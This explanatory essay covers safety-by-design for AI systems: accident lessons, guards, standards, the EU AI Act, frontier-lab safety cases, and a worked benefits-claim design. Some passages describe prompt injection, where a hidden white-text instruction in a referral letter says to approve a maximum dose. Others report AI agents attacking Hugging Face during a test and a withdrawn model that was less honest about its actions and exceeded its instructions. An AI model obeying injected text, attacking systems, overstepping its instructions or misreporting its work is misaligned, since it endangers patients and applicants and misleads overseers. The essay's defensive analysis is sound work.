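Rudin and London disagree about which model an office should choose, but system-safety engineers assume that any model will sometimes be wrong. They treat safety as a property of the whole system in use, including its staff, rules, deadlines and appeals. A mediocre model whose errors are reliably stopped before they reach anyone can do less harm than an excellent model without that safeguard. Safety by design means looking for possible harms before building the system, then shaping its requirements, architecture, testing and operation to prevent them.

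### Lessons from accidents

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed much of this approach by studying accidents that involved software. In 1993 she and Clark Turner published an investigation of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, some of whom died. Its software contained errors, as did the software of the older Therac-20, but the Therac-20 also had separate hardware that stopped the beam when the settings were dangerous. The manufacturer left some of this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead.

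Software can also cause an accident while meeting its specification. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, most likely because the software registered a jolt from the unfolding legs as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew that the sensors could produce such signals, but the software requirements didn't mention them. Making software follow its specification more reliably doesn't prevent this kind of accident. Leveson concluded that nearly all serious software accidents of the previous twenty years came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors.

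She defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. A train moving with its doors open is a hazard. The designer can't control whether a passenger leans on the door, but can make sure the train never moves with its doors open.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) turns seven of Leveson's lessons into advice on AI. One is that an operator's mistake usually has causes in the operator's surroundings. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona, while the test driver was looking at her phone. The car had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that the car's software kept changing its classification of her between "vehicle", "bicycle", "other"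 and "unknown", and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. American investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision and an inadequate safety culture.

Dobbe also discusses the Dutch childcare benefits affair. He argues that whoever controls a process needs a goal with safety limits, the power to act, a way to observe the results and an adequate model of the process. The tax authority could act on a risk score, but its system did not account for what a false accusation would do to a family. Dobbe says AI played a central role in the harm, but analysts using his method would also have caught the all-or-nothing repayment rule, because listing "a family owes a ruinous sum because of an unproven suspicion" as a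 hazard would have required them to examine everything that could produce it. The people who built the risk model had no power over the repayment rule, which is why Leveson extends the analysis to managers, regulators and lawmakers.

### How far to trust the learned part

Bloomfield and Rushby, two computer scientists with long experience of safety-critical software, contrast two approaches to a learned component. In what they call the trustworthiness perspective, developers train, test and restrict the model until they are willing to vouch for it. In the dependability perspective, engineers place little trust in the model and surround it with simpler parts that they can vouch for. Bloomfield and Rushby expect most systems to combine the two but prefer to stay close to the second.

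The simpler parts include guards, which check the model's output and can block it. For example, an AI program may fly a drone freely inside a permitted area, while an ordinary navigation system takes over if the drone is about to leave. Similarly, if a hospital uses a language model to draft prescriptions from doctors' notes, a short conventional program could look up the maximum dose for the patient's weight and hold any order that exceeds it. Engineers can check every line of that program, so they don't need to understand the model to guard against this one hazard.

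The guard also needs a reliable weight. Taking it from the ward's scales keeps the check independent of the model. If the guard instead uses the model's summary of the notes, and the model misreads 52 kg as 82 kg, the check will use the wrong weight. This problem is severe in self-driving cars, because usually only learned software can recognise the cyclist whom the guard is supposed to protect.

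Two imperfect layers can be much safer together than either is alone. Suppose the model drafts a toxic dose once in 1,000 orders, and the guard misses one toxic dose in 1,000. If the guard's misses are independent of the model's errors, a toxic dose gets through in one order in a million. A hospital could feasibly test each layer for a rate of one in 1,000, but not a single component for one in a million. The calculation fails, however, when one cause defeats both layers. If one in 100 of the model's toxic doses results from a wrong weight in the patient's record, which both layers use, the guard lets all of those through, and the total rises to about 11 in a million orders. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to prove that two layers fail independently, and no strong reason to assume it.

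Guards can also create hazards. If the dose check holds too many correct orders, patients wait for their medicine and doctors get used to overriding the check. Many errors, such as a wrong diagnosis or an unfair decision, can't be caught by a simple check against a table. Where a language model may be biased, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running the same case again with a different race or gender and comparing the decisions, though they admit this gives only weak assurance.

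### Secure by design

Computer security has a similar movement. In 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began a campaign called Secure by Design, which urges software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security. A year later, 68 companies signed its voluntary pledge to work towards goals such as wider use of multi-factor authentication and fewer default passwords. Like Leveson, CISA considers how design contributes to users' mistakes, so if thousands of customers never change a default password, it wants the maker to stop shipping products with one.

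Many security flaws, however, have a known fix. Microsoft has attributed about 70% of its vulnerabilities to errors in how programs handle memory, and developers can prevent most of these by using a memory-safe programming language. No comparable change eliminates hallucination. Security engineers also face attackers who search for weak points, whereas most hallucinations are accidental.

Prompt injection concerns both fields. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a document that a language model will read. A referral letter could contain the words "approve the maximum dose" in white type on a white page. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that such attacks succeed because many AI systems don't reliably distinguish instructions from data. They would therefore separate generation from authorisation, so that the model can propose an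 action but software outside it decides whether the action goes ahead. Low-risk actions could run automatically, medium-risk ones would need confirmation from a person with the evidence on screen, and high-risk ones would need an independent check. The system would also record the evidence for each action, the model's uncertainty and the rule that allowed the action.

The principle is familiar from banks, which have long had one clerk enter a large payment and another release it. Kasneci and Kasneci's paper is a perspective piece with no new experiment, so it doesn't test how well such checks catch errors in practice. Their argument doesn't depend on how good the model is, because even a very accurate one may obey a forged instruction.

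### The process in order

Safety engineers work in steps that each produce a document or a decision, and they return to earlier steps whenever they discover a new hazard. The hospital's prescription software illustrates this process.

The work begins with a statement of intended use. The hospital might limit the software to adult wards and 200 common drugs, exclude chemotherapy, and record its assumptions, for instance that nurses weigh every patient on admission. Bloomfield and Rushby believe such assumptions about the surroundings are often the hardest and most error-prone part of the job. If nurses skip the weighing on busy nights, the dose guard has no reliable weight to use in its checks.

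The team then draws up a hazard log, which lists the losses it wants to prevent and the states that could lead to them. Here the main loss is an injured patient, and one hazard is an active order for a toxic dose. In Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the team considers how each action in the system could be wrong, missing, badly timed, or too long or short. For prescriptions, examples include an overdose, a forgotten drug, an antibiotic that arrives a day late and a painkiller that nobody stops. In an older method, HAZOP, analysts ask what would happen if an output were "late", "wrong" or "absent". Bloomfield and Rushby would add "is a lie" and "is biased" for AI.

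The team derives a list of safety requirements from the log and names someone responsible for each. A good requirement describes what must be true on the ward without specifying how the software achieves it. For example, no order above the maximum dose may reach the pharmacy unless a second doctor has approved it. "The model must be 99% accurate" is a poor safety requirement because it permits any kind of error in the remaining 1%. Some requirements concern people. For instance, the second doctor must have enough time to read the order.

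Engineers then choose an architecture, which determines which part enforces each requirement and what happens when a part fails. They try to keep the critical functions few and simple, and to isolate them from the rest of the software. The hospital might run the dose guard separately and send every order to a pharmacist whenever the guard stops working. The team can also conclude that no design makes the risk acceptable and leave the model out.

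Verification produces a report on whether a system that met its specification would satisfy the safety requirements, whether the finished software meets the specification, and whether anything else in the software, such as an unused part of a code library, could do harm.

Testing provides more assurance about parts that engineers understand. With no other information, 1,000 hours without a failure imply about an even chance of another 1,000. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers have examined a program and are already 95% confident that it has no faults, the same 1,000 hours make roughly another 10,000 likely. Bloomfield and Rushby don't think anyone can justify such confidence in the inner workings of a large neural network. An hour spent testing the guard therefore provides much more assurance than an hour spent testing the model.

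The safety case combines all this into a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. The hospital's main claim might be that the software causes no more than one toxic dose per million orders. That claim depends on smaller claims that the guard holds every order above the limit, that the recorded weights are right, and that second doctors read the orders they approve. Each claim needs evidence and an explanation of why the evidence supports it. While writing the case, the team may find that its only evidence about second doctors is a memo telling them to be careful, which does not show that they read the orders. A named manager then decides whether the system may go live.

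Once the system is running, the hospital keeps an incident log, a record of changes and a few warning indicators. If the guard starts holding 8 orders in 1,000 instead of 2, something has changed, even if no toxic dose has reached a patient. When there is a new version of the model, the team goes back to the hazard log and the tests. Dobbe cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that organisations under pressure to cut costs tend to drift towards higher risk in predictable ways. Staff who fear blame will keep quiet about near misses, so Dobbe also wants reporting systems that don't punish the people who use them.

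### What the safety standards require

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety equipment, such as the system that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. It requires a company to carry out a hazard and risk analysis, then give each protective function a safety integrity level (SIL) based on how much risk it must remove. The table shows each level's failure limit for functions that have to act no more than once a year, and the number of faultless trials that would support that limit with 95% confidence.

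| Level | Permitted chance of failing when needed | Faultless trials |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | below 1 in 10 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | below 1 in 100 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

The standard also sets out methods for specifying, writing and reviewing software, which become stricter at higher levels, so developers can't claim a level by running the trials alone. The standard assumes that people write down what a program must do, write code that does it, and trace each requirement to the code.

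A neural network doesn't fit this pattern. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, so developers train a network on examples. A reviewer therefore can't trace a requirement such as "recognise pedestrians in the rain" to any line of code. Engineers also normally measure how much of the code their tests have run, but a single photograph runs almost all the code of a typical image network. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes several attempts to address these problems, including AMLAS, a method for building a safety case alongside a machine-learning component.

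ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, gives guidance on AI in safety functions but sets no requirements. It classifies AI technology by whether engineers can assure its safety with existing standards, can do so only with additional measures, or have no known way to do so. It also classifies how AI is used, from making decisions within a safety function to working where other safeguards prevent it from affecting safety. A developer who can't assure a model's safety can therefore look for a less critical use for it.

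Carmakers have more detailed guidance. ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, covers faults in electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers functions that cause danger without any fault, such as when a camera can't see well enough in fog. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, extends both to AI. As *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains, developers first decide which parts ISO 26262 still covers, then apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the AI system and its models. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers derive the AI's safety requirements from its role in the vehicle, the range of inputs it must handle, safety analyses, and weaknesses that emerge in use.

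*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that ISO/PAS 8800 moves attention from code to data and tools, but assumes that someone has already converted an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into a permitted error rate for the AI. There is no settled method for doing this for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. One way to demand less of the AI is to add an independent monitor that serves as the safety mechanism ISO 26262 requires, as *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes.

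None of these standards was written for a benefits office. IEC 61508 defines harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment, so a wrongful accusation of fraud would not count as harm. An office can use the standards' method, but it has to draw up its own list of harms.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Articles 9 to 15 of the EU's AI Act make parts of this process legal duties for high-risk systems, including many that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Article 9 is the closest to hazard analysis. It applies to providers, the organisations that develop such a system or put their name on it. They must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. They must also remove or reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, and keep the analysis up to date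 throughout the system's life.

Article 10 covers training and testing data, and Article 11 covers technical documentation. Article 12 requires automatic logs, and Article 13 requires instructions for the organisation that uses the system. Article 14 covers human oversight, and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and credit. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

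The Act is broader than IEC 61508 because it covers violations of people's rights, but it is less demanding in some ways. None of the seven articles requires a safety case or an independent guard, and Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans only as options. Article 14 relies on people who can understand the system, overrule it and stop it. According to research Dobbe cites, such oversight can become a formality and leave front-line staff blamed for failures they couldn't have prevented.

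The Act regulates general-purpose models separately. It presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities associated with "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) object in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that this threshold could miss smaller systems that are deeply embedded in important institutions. The gap matters less for systems used in benefits and credit decisions, because Articles 9 to 15 apply to high-risk systems of any size.

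### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want mathematical guarantees of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, sets out a programme with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in that world model.

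For the hospital, the world model might describe how the concentration of a drug in the blood depends on the dose, the patient's weight and kidney function. The specification might require that

P(toxic concentration | dose, patient) ≤ 1/1,000,000

The verifier would have to prove this for every dose the system could prescribe to any patient within its stated use. The main appeal of such a proof is that it would cover cases no tester had thought of. Engineers can already prove something similar on a small scale, that a dose guard never releases an order above the limit in its table.

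Bloomfield and Rushby call guaranteed safe AI "speculative". Engineers have good equations for some drugs, but nobody has a world model that predicts how a family will cope with a demand for €20,000. The proof also holds only within the model. If the equations are wrong for patients with a rare liver condition, those patients may be poisoned even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for weaker versions of each component, down to ordinary testing, so developers can adopt parts of the programme without waiting for the rest.

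A specification can also leave out a harm. The formula above, for example, does not rule out a safe dose of the wrong drug. Leveson's findings on flawed requirements suggest that such omissions will be a common kind of failure, and a proof that the system meets its specification does not prevent them. The best available reply is that critics can at least correct a written specification. A pharmacist can read the list, notice that it omits wrong drugs and have the team add them. She cannot do this with a model that has learned its limits from thousands of examples, because there is no list to read. This kind of review only works if the team asks pharmacists, patients and others who know where things go wrong, and keeps asking after the system goes live.

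### Models with no fixed purpose

A hazard analysis starts from a stated use, and a general-purpose language model doesn't have one. The same model may draft prescriptions, write software and advise a teenager on a break-up. Dobbe considers large language models unsafe by design, because they are so complex and flexible that developers struggle to set reasonable safety requirements for them.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that an organisation can analyse the specific system it builds around the model. A medical adviser doesn't need to discuss chemical weapons, so its designers can block the subject and remove a class of hazards. This puts much of the work on the hospital or benefits office, which knows the use but can't see inside the model. This approach also works only if people keep to the stated use. Steven Schwartz treated ChatGPT as a search engine for case law, and his firm had nothing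 in place to stop him from filing what ChatGPT produced.

The developer still has to consider hazards that come from the model itself, however it is used, such as breaking out of a test environment. AI companies have begun to write safety cases that address these hazards.

### Safety cases at AI companies

British nuclear regulators formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries adopted them later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) proposed them for the most capable AI models, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety policies. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, Anthropic's 2025 policy called for an "affirmative case" that identifies the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced those risks.

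Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think this work uses the term "safety case" but leaves out much of the method. Engineers in other industries start the safety case when design begins and maintain it until the system is retired. Much of the AI literature focuses on whether to release a finished model, and bases the case for its safety on tests that found no dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where confidence in an engine comes from decisions made throughout its design, and test results are only part of the evidence. They also found a published example that linked evidence directly to a claim with no argument connecting the two.

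OpenAI moved closer to the older practice in September 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

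The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn gives more detail in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (Bu, 2026). Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the case, and the training team must answer it. Senior reviewers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice at that point. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to its next stage.

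Outsiders will check some of this. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's earlier promise of employee-level access.

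A hospital can't use any of these documents in place of its own safety case. They cover whether a model might deceive its developers or escape from a test, and give no evidence about how often it misreads a patient's weight.

### When the safety case becomes paperwork

Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as a way to document this.

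Feakins and colleagues report a similar complaint about AI safety cases from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks they distort people's judgment and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues agree about the danger, which engineers call "paper safety", but answer that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk from the start of development. The problem arises when people write the case at the end to justify a decision they have already made.

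A dissenting report of the kind OpenAI describes is a sensible precaution because its writer has a reason to look for what the main team missed. It would be more convincing if the writer's career didn't depend on the same company. Readers can also check whether a safety case has ever led to a design change. If a hospital's case went through several drafts without one, the team was probably only documenting the design.

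### Deadlines

Release deadlines can override even a good safety process. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees warned executives about poor monitoring during model tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees say the company added no safeguards. In People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's safety framework and has since left, blames a culture of sprinting from one launch to the next. OpenAI says it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

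It has done so at least once. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, another commentary by Mowshowitz, says the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. The cancellation shows that a company can give up a launch for safety reasons, though this one did so after a public disaster and under heavy scrutiny.

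Commercial pressure affects safety in other industries too. Dobbe describes how Boeing, competing to update its 737, bypassed checks on how new engines would affect the aircraft's automatic controls. Two 737 MAX aircraft then crashed, in an industry famous for its safety culture. System-safety engineers conclude that a safety analysis must treat deadlines and budgets as causes of hazards, and that someone outside the project must have the power to stop it. American regulators used that power when they grounded the 737 MAX in 2019.

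A hospital or benefits office can apply the same principle on a small scale. It can let someone who isn't responsible for the project's budget decide whether the system goes live, and state in the supplier's contract that the system can't launch until that person has accepted the safety case.

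## A benefits system designed for safety, step by step

Suppose a public office receives 10,000 claims a month for an income supplement and wants to use a language model to read the payslips, leases and letters that applicants send in. The office, its rules, its applicants and any figures below without a cited source are invented, but the plan is realistic. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that American states have begun giving AI some of the work on benefit claims, and warns that a small discrepancy in reported income can make people lose benefits they are entitled to. In December 2025 Nava, a company that builds software for public services, was piloting a tool that checks whether applicants' documents meet a programme's requirements.

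The invented supplement is €180 a month for a single adult whose gross pay is below €1,600 a month. Households with children have higher limits.

### The naive design

The quickest way to build the system is to give the model the whole file and the regulations, and have it decide the claim and write the letter. This would handle most claims correctly. But because the model reads the documents and applies the rules in one step, officials can't tell whether a wrong decision came from a misread payslip or a misapplied exception.

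Models can misapply exceptions very consistently. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented set of spacecraft regulations. They ran the seven failed cases ten times each, and all 70 answers were wrong. A prompt meant to fix this lowered accuracy to 65%, because the model started approving cases it should have refused.

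By April the model's error rate on these cases had dropped from 10% to 1.5%, although its name and version number hadn't changed. An office using the model would have had no notice of the change. Newer models may do better still. The paper comes from Aethis, whose product applies such rules in ordinary code.

### From hazards to requirements

The office starts with a hazard log, as the hospital did. One hazard is a refusal based on an invented fact, such as a partner's income of €900 when no document mentions a partner. Another is a refusal that nobody can explain. The applicant gets a letter saying they earn too much, but no official can show which document and rule led to that conclusion.

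The last is an error repeated across thousands of claims. A tired clerk misreads a few files, but a software fault affects every file of the same type until someone notices. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud-detection system that Michigan introduced in 2013. It falsely accused more than 20,000 people who had claimed unemployment benefits, and some faced fines of up to $100,000.

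The team turns each hazard into a requirement it can test.

| Hazard | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal based on an invented fact | Every fact behind a refusal has a quotation that exists in the file, and an official has confirmed what it means | Plant 300 invented facts in test files; none may reach a decision letter |
| Refusal nobody can explain | Within one working day, the office can show the facts, quotations, rules and calculation behind any refusal | Draw 100 past refusals at random and rerun them; every result must be the same |
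| Repeated error | The office has a 95% chance of finding, within two months, any fault that causes 40 or more wrong payments a month | Plant such a fault in a trial and see whether the routine checks find it |

### Dividing the work

In the safe design, the model's only job is to fill in a record of five facts: the applicant's gross monthly pay, the pay period, the number of adults in the household, the number of dependent children and the address. For each fact, it must give a value, copy the line it came from and name the page. The model has no connection to the payment system or to the program that prints letters. If a document contains hidden instructions to approve the claim, they can at most corrupt a fact, which must then pass the same checks as any other.

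Ordinary code searches the document for the quoted line, confirms that the line contains the value and records its exact position. If the code can't find the line, it discards the value, and an official has to find the fact herself. If the line appears in several places, the claim counts as doubtful.

Code should do this search because models are poor at pointing to their evidence. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 370 business documents. The best scored 95.6% for extracting the right values but only 46.4% when it also had to mark the exact words on the page. General-purpose models returned no locations by default. The researchers work for the company whose product came first, which is a reason to doubt the ranking, but they had less reason to understate the 46.4%, since it is their own product's score.

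The code then compares each value with what the applicant wrote on the form and works out the entitlement from published rules that programmers have written as code. Writing legal rules as code goes back to 1986, when Marek Sergot and colleagues turned the British Nationality Act into a program. Current examples include OpenFisca and PolicyEngine.

Coded rules can also contain errors, and an error affects everyone the rule covers. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) describes some details that are easy to get wrong: an old rule may continue to apply until a stated date after its replacement takes effect, or a person's status this year may depend on facts from last year. The office therefore stores every version of its rules with dates, and tests the code against claims that officials or tribunals have settled.

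A claim goes to an official if any check fails or if the rules produce a refusal. The code may pay a claim by itself only when every check passes and the rules grant the supplement. The model can't issue any decisions.

### Marta Lind's payslip

Marta Lind works in a bakery and earns €1,240 a month before tax. She enters that figure on the form and uploads her February payslip, which has columns headed "This month" and "Year to date". Further down, one line reads "Gross pay 1,240.00 2,480.00". The model copies the line correctly but gives the year-to-date figure, €2,480, as her monthly pay.

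The quotation check finds the line on the payslip and 2,480.00 in the line, so it accepts the value. A check for invented text can't help here because the model hasn't invented anything.

The comparison with the form does reveal a mismatch, because Lind wrote 1,240. The rules also produce a refusal, since 2,480 is above the limit. Either result is enough to send the claim to an official. The official's screen shows the payslip with the line highlighted, and she has to type in the monthly pay before she can see the model's figure, so she has to read the payslip herself. She types 1,240. The code recalculates and grants €180 a month, and the official releases the payment. Under the naive design, Lind would have received a letter saying that she earned too much.

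Suppose Lind had copied the year-to-date figure onto the form as well. The two figures would agree and no check would fail. The claim would still reach an official because the result is a refusal, but the official would get no warning about the pay.

The system has weaker safeguards against errors in the applicant's favour. A warehouse worker's payslip might show his shift bonus on a second page. If he and the model both report only the total on the first page, the code pays him a supplement he isn't entitled to, and no official sees the file.

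### What a quotation proves

Quotation checks work well against invented text, but they also raise false alarms. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) reports that such a check effectively eliminated hallucinated wording in extracts from criminal-court opinions. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) searched for 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals and found 90.12% of them word for word. Some of the rest failed only because of how the database stored quotation marks.

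A match proves that the words are in the document, but not that they mean what the model takes them to mean. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numbers in papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A check that looked for the number anywhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these misplaced numbers.

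Their own checker also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels attached to it in the files. It certifies a number only if the match is better than for ten slightly altered versions of that number. People agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, but it certified only 23% of the total. A language model given the same evidence recognised more of the sound numbers but also accepted about three times as many misplaced ones. Most of the numbers the checker couldn't certify were sound, so an office should open the file when a check fails and never refuse a claim on that basis.

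Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, built a system similar to the office's design for checking doctors' bills. Code selects the fee schedule in force on the treatment date and checks quantities and forbidden combinations. A model judges only whether the doctor's notes support each item, and must quote them. The researchers tested this system with four open models on 36 invented cases and compared it with a version in which the model did everything at once.

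Dividing the work helped two of the models and hurt the other two. The largest, with 31 billion weights, fell from 35 correct cases to 28. Requiring a quotation eliminated 21 judgments over two versions of the test, 19 of which were correct but lacked a usable quotation. The test is small, but it gives no reason to expect that dividing the work will make a model's answers more accurate. The better argument for dividing the work is that people can trace a decision to a line and a rule, and correct either one.

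### An ordinary month

How many errors would the design leave? That depends on assumptions the office would have to replace with measurements:

- If officials read every file correctly, they would approve 8,000 of the 10,000 claims.
- The model misreads a deciding fact in 5% of valid claims and 5% of invalid ones, and each misreading reverses the result.
- One misreading in five comes with an invented quotation. The quotation check catches all of these and none of the others.
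- The comparison with the form catches 75% of the others.
- The checks raise a false alarm on 5% of the valid claims that the model read correctly.
- Officials spend twenty minutes on a file, put right 90% of the errors in the files they receive and never spoil a correct one.

If each of five facts is wrong 1% of the time, 1 − 0.99⁵ of claims, or 4.9%, contain at least one error, which is roughly in line with the best scores in *ExtractBench*. Using a single rate for all facts is a simplification, because *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested commercial systems on standard-format documents, found that they read amounts well and dates much worse. The share of invented quotations is based on Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who studied a different kind of document. The figures for the form comparison, the false alarms and the officials are guesses.

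| | Valid claims | Invalid claims |
|---|---|---|
| Misread by the model | 400 | 100 |
| Caught by the quotation check | 80 | 20 |
| Caught by comparison with the form | 240 | 60 |
| Caught by neither | 80 | 20 |
| Sent to an official | 400 | 80 |
| Still wrong at the end | 40 | 28 |

The naive design would refuse 400 people who qualify and pay 100 who don't. The safe design reduces these 500 errors to 68. Officials receive 2,760 files: 1,900 correct refusals, 480 misread claims and 380 false alarms. Reading these files takes 920 hours, compared with 3,333 hours to read every claim by hand.

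The number of people wrongly refused depends entirely on how many errors the officials miss, because they review every refusal, whether or not a check has failed. If they missed 30% of errors instead of 10%, 120 people would lose the supplement instead of 40. The automatic checks prevent wrong payments and show officials where to look for errors.

### When two checks fail on the same claims

The table assumes that officials are just as alert when no check has failed. The chance that a misreading gets past both the automatic checks and the official is

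P(both miss) = P(checks miss) × P(official misses | checks miss)

The checks miss 80 of the 400 errors in valid claims, or 20%. If the official then misses 10% of those 80, 8 errors get through, or 2% of the 400. But officials who have learned that errors usually come with a warning may be less careful when there isn't one. If they miss half of the 80, 40 errors get through, or 10% of the 400. Officials also miss 32 errors in claims that did carry a warning, so the office wrongly refuses 72 people instead of 40.

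The warehouse payslip also leads the office to pay more invalid claims. Suppose it causes 40 of the 80 invalid-claim misreadings that come with a real quotation. The workers copy the same incomplete total onto the form, so the comparison misses all 40, though it still catches 30 of the other 40. The office now pays 50 invalid claims that no official sees and 5 that an official gets wrong, for a total of 55 instead of 28.

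Together these changes raise the number of errors from 68 to 127, although the model misreads the same number of claims as before. Officials receive 30 fewer files, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement.

Shared software can have the same effect. If the program that turns scans into text reads 1,240 as 1,840, the model receives the wrong number, and the quotation check passes because it uses the same faulty text.

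### Logs, samples and the stop rule

For every claim, the office logs the documents, the model's version and exact output, the result of each check, the versions of the code and the rules, and anything an official changed. To replay a claim, staff run the stored facts through the stored rules. They don't rerun the model, because its output might differ.

Each month someone also reads 300 randomly chosen claims that the code paid by itself, which takes 100 hours. In the bad month there are 7,270 such claims, and the warehouse payslip affects 40 of them. The chance that the sample contains at least one is

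1 − (1 − 300/7,270)⁴⁰ ≈ 81%

After two months it is 97%, so the sample meets the office's requirement, as long as the reader turns to the second page. Staff need only one example, because they can then search the log for every claim with a payslip from that employer.

The Dutch affair is a warning about reclaiming wrong payments, so the office could promise not to reclaim money it paid because of its own misreading. The 28 wrong payments from an ordinary month would cost at most €60,480 if nobody found them for a year. The design saves about 2,300 hours of work on the same month's claims, worth about €92,500 at €40 an hour, so the office could afford the promise but would give up much of the saving.

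If a fault affects only one employer's payslips, only those claims need to go to officials. The stop rule covers more serious events: an invented fact in a refusal letter, a replay that gives a different result, more than four wrong payments in a monthly sample (fewer than one is normal), or an unannounced model change. After any of these, the whole office returns to manual work until the person responsible for safety allows a restart.

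Stopping the system is hard because manual work needs 23 full-time officials, while the new system needs about seven. If the office has let the others go, stopping the system creates a backlog of nearly 7,000 claims a month, and managers will be tempted to explain away the next alarm. So the office has to keep trained staff it can call back, or pay claims provisionally on the applicants' own figures while the system is off.

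### Testing and release

The team first runs the system on 3,000 old claims with settled answers, including refusals that applicants overturned on appeal, and counts errors separately for each fact and each large employer. It then plants the 300 invented facts. If the checks stop all of them, the 3/p rule supports a miss rate below 1%. The team also plants real quotations with the wrong figure, like Lind's, half of them with a matching mistake on the form, to measure how often officials miss an error that comes without a warning.

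For the next month, the system runs alongside the officials without affecting any claim. A trial then randomly assigns each claim either to the new system or to officials working as before.

Colorado's experience shows why the trial needs both groups. Magesh and colleagues built a tool that drafts follow-up questions for officials who decide unemployment claims in the state. It did much better than the state's historical records, and the officials liked it. But in a randomised trial on real past claims, officials without the tool did just as well and worked just as quickly. An office that compared the tool only with past records would have credited it with an improvement it didn't cause.

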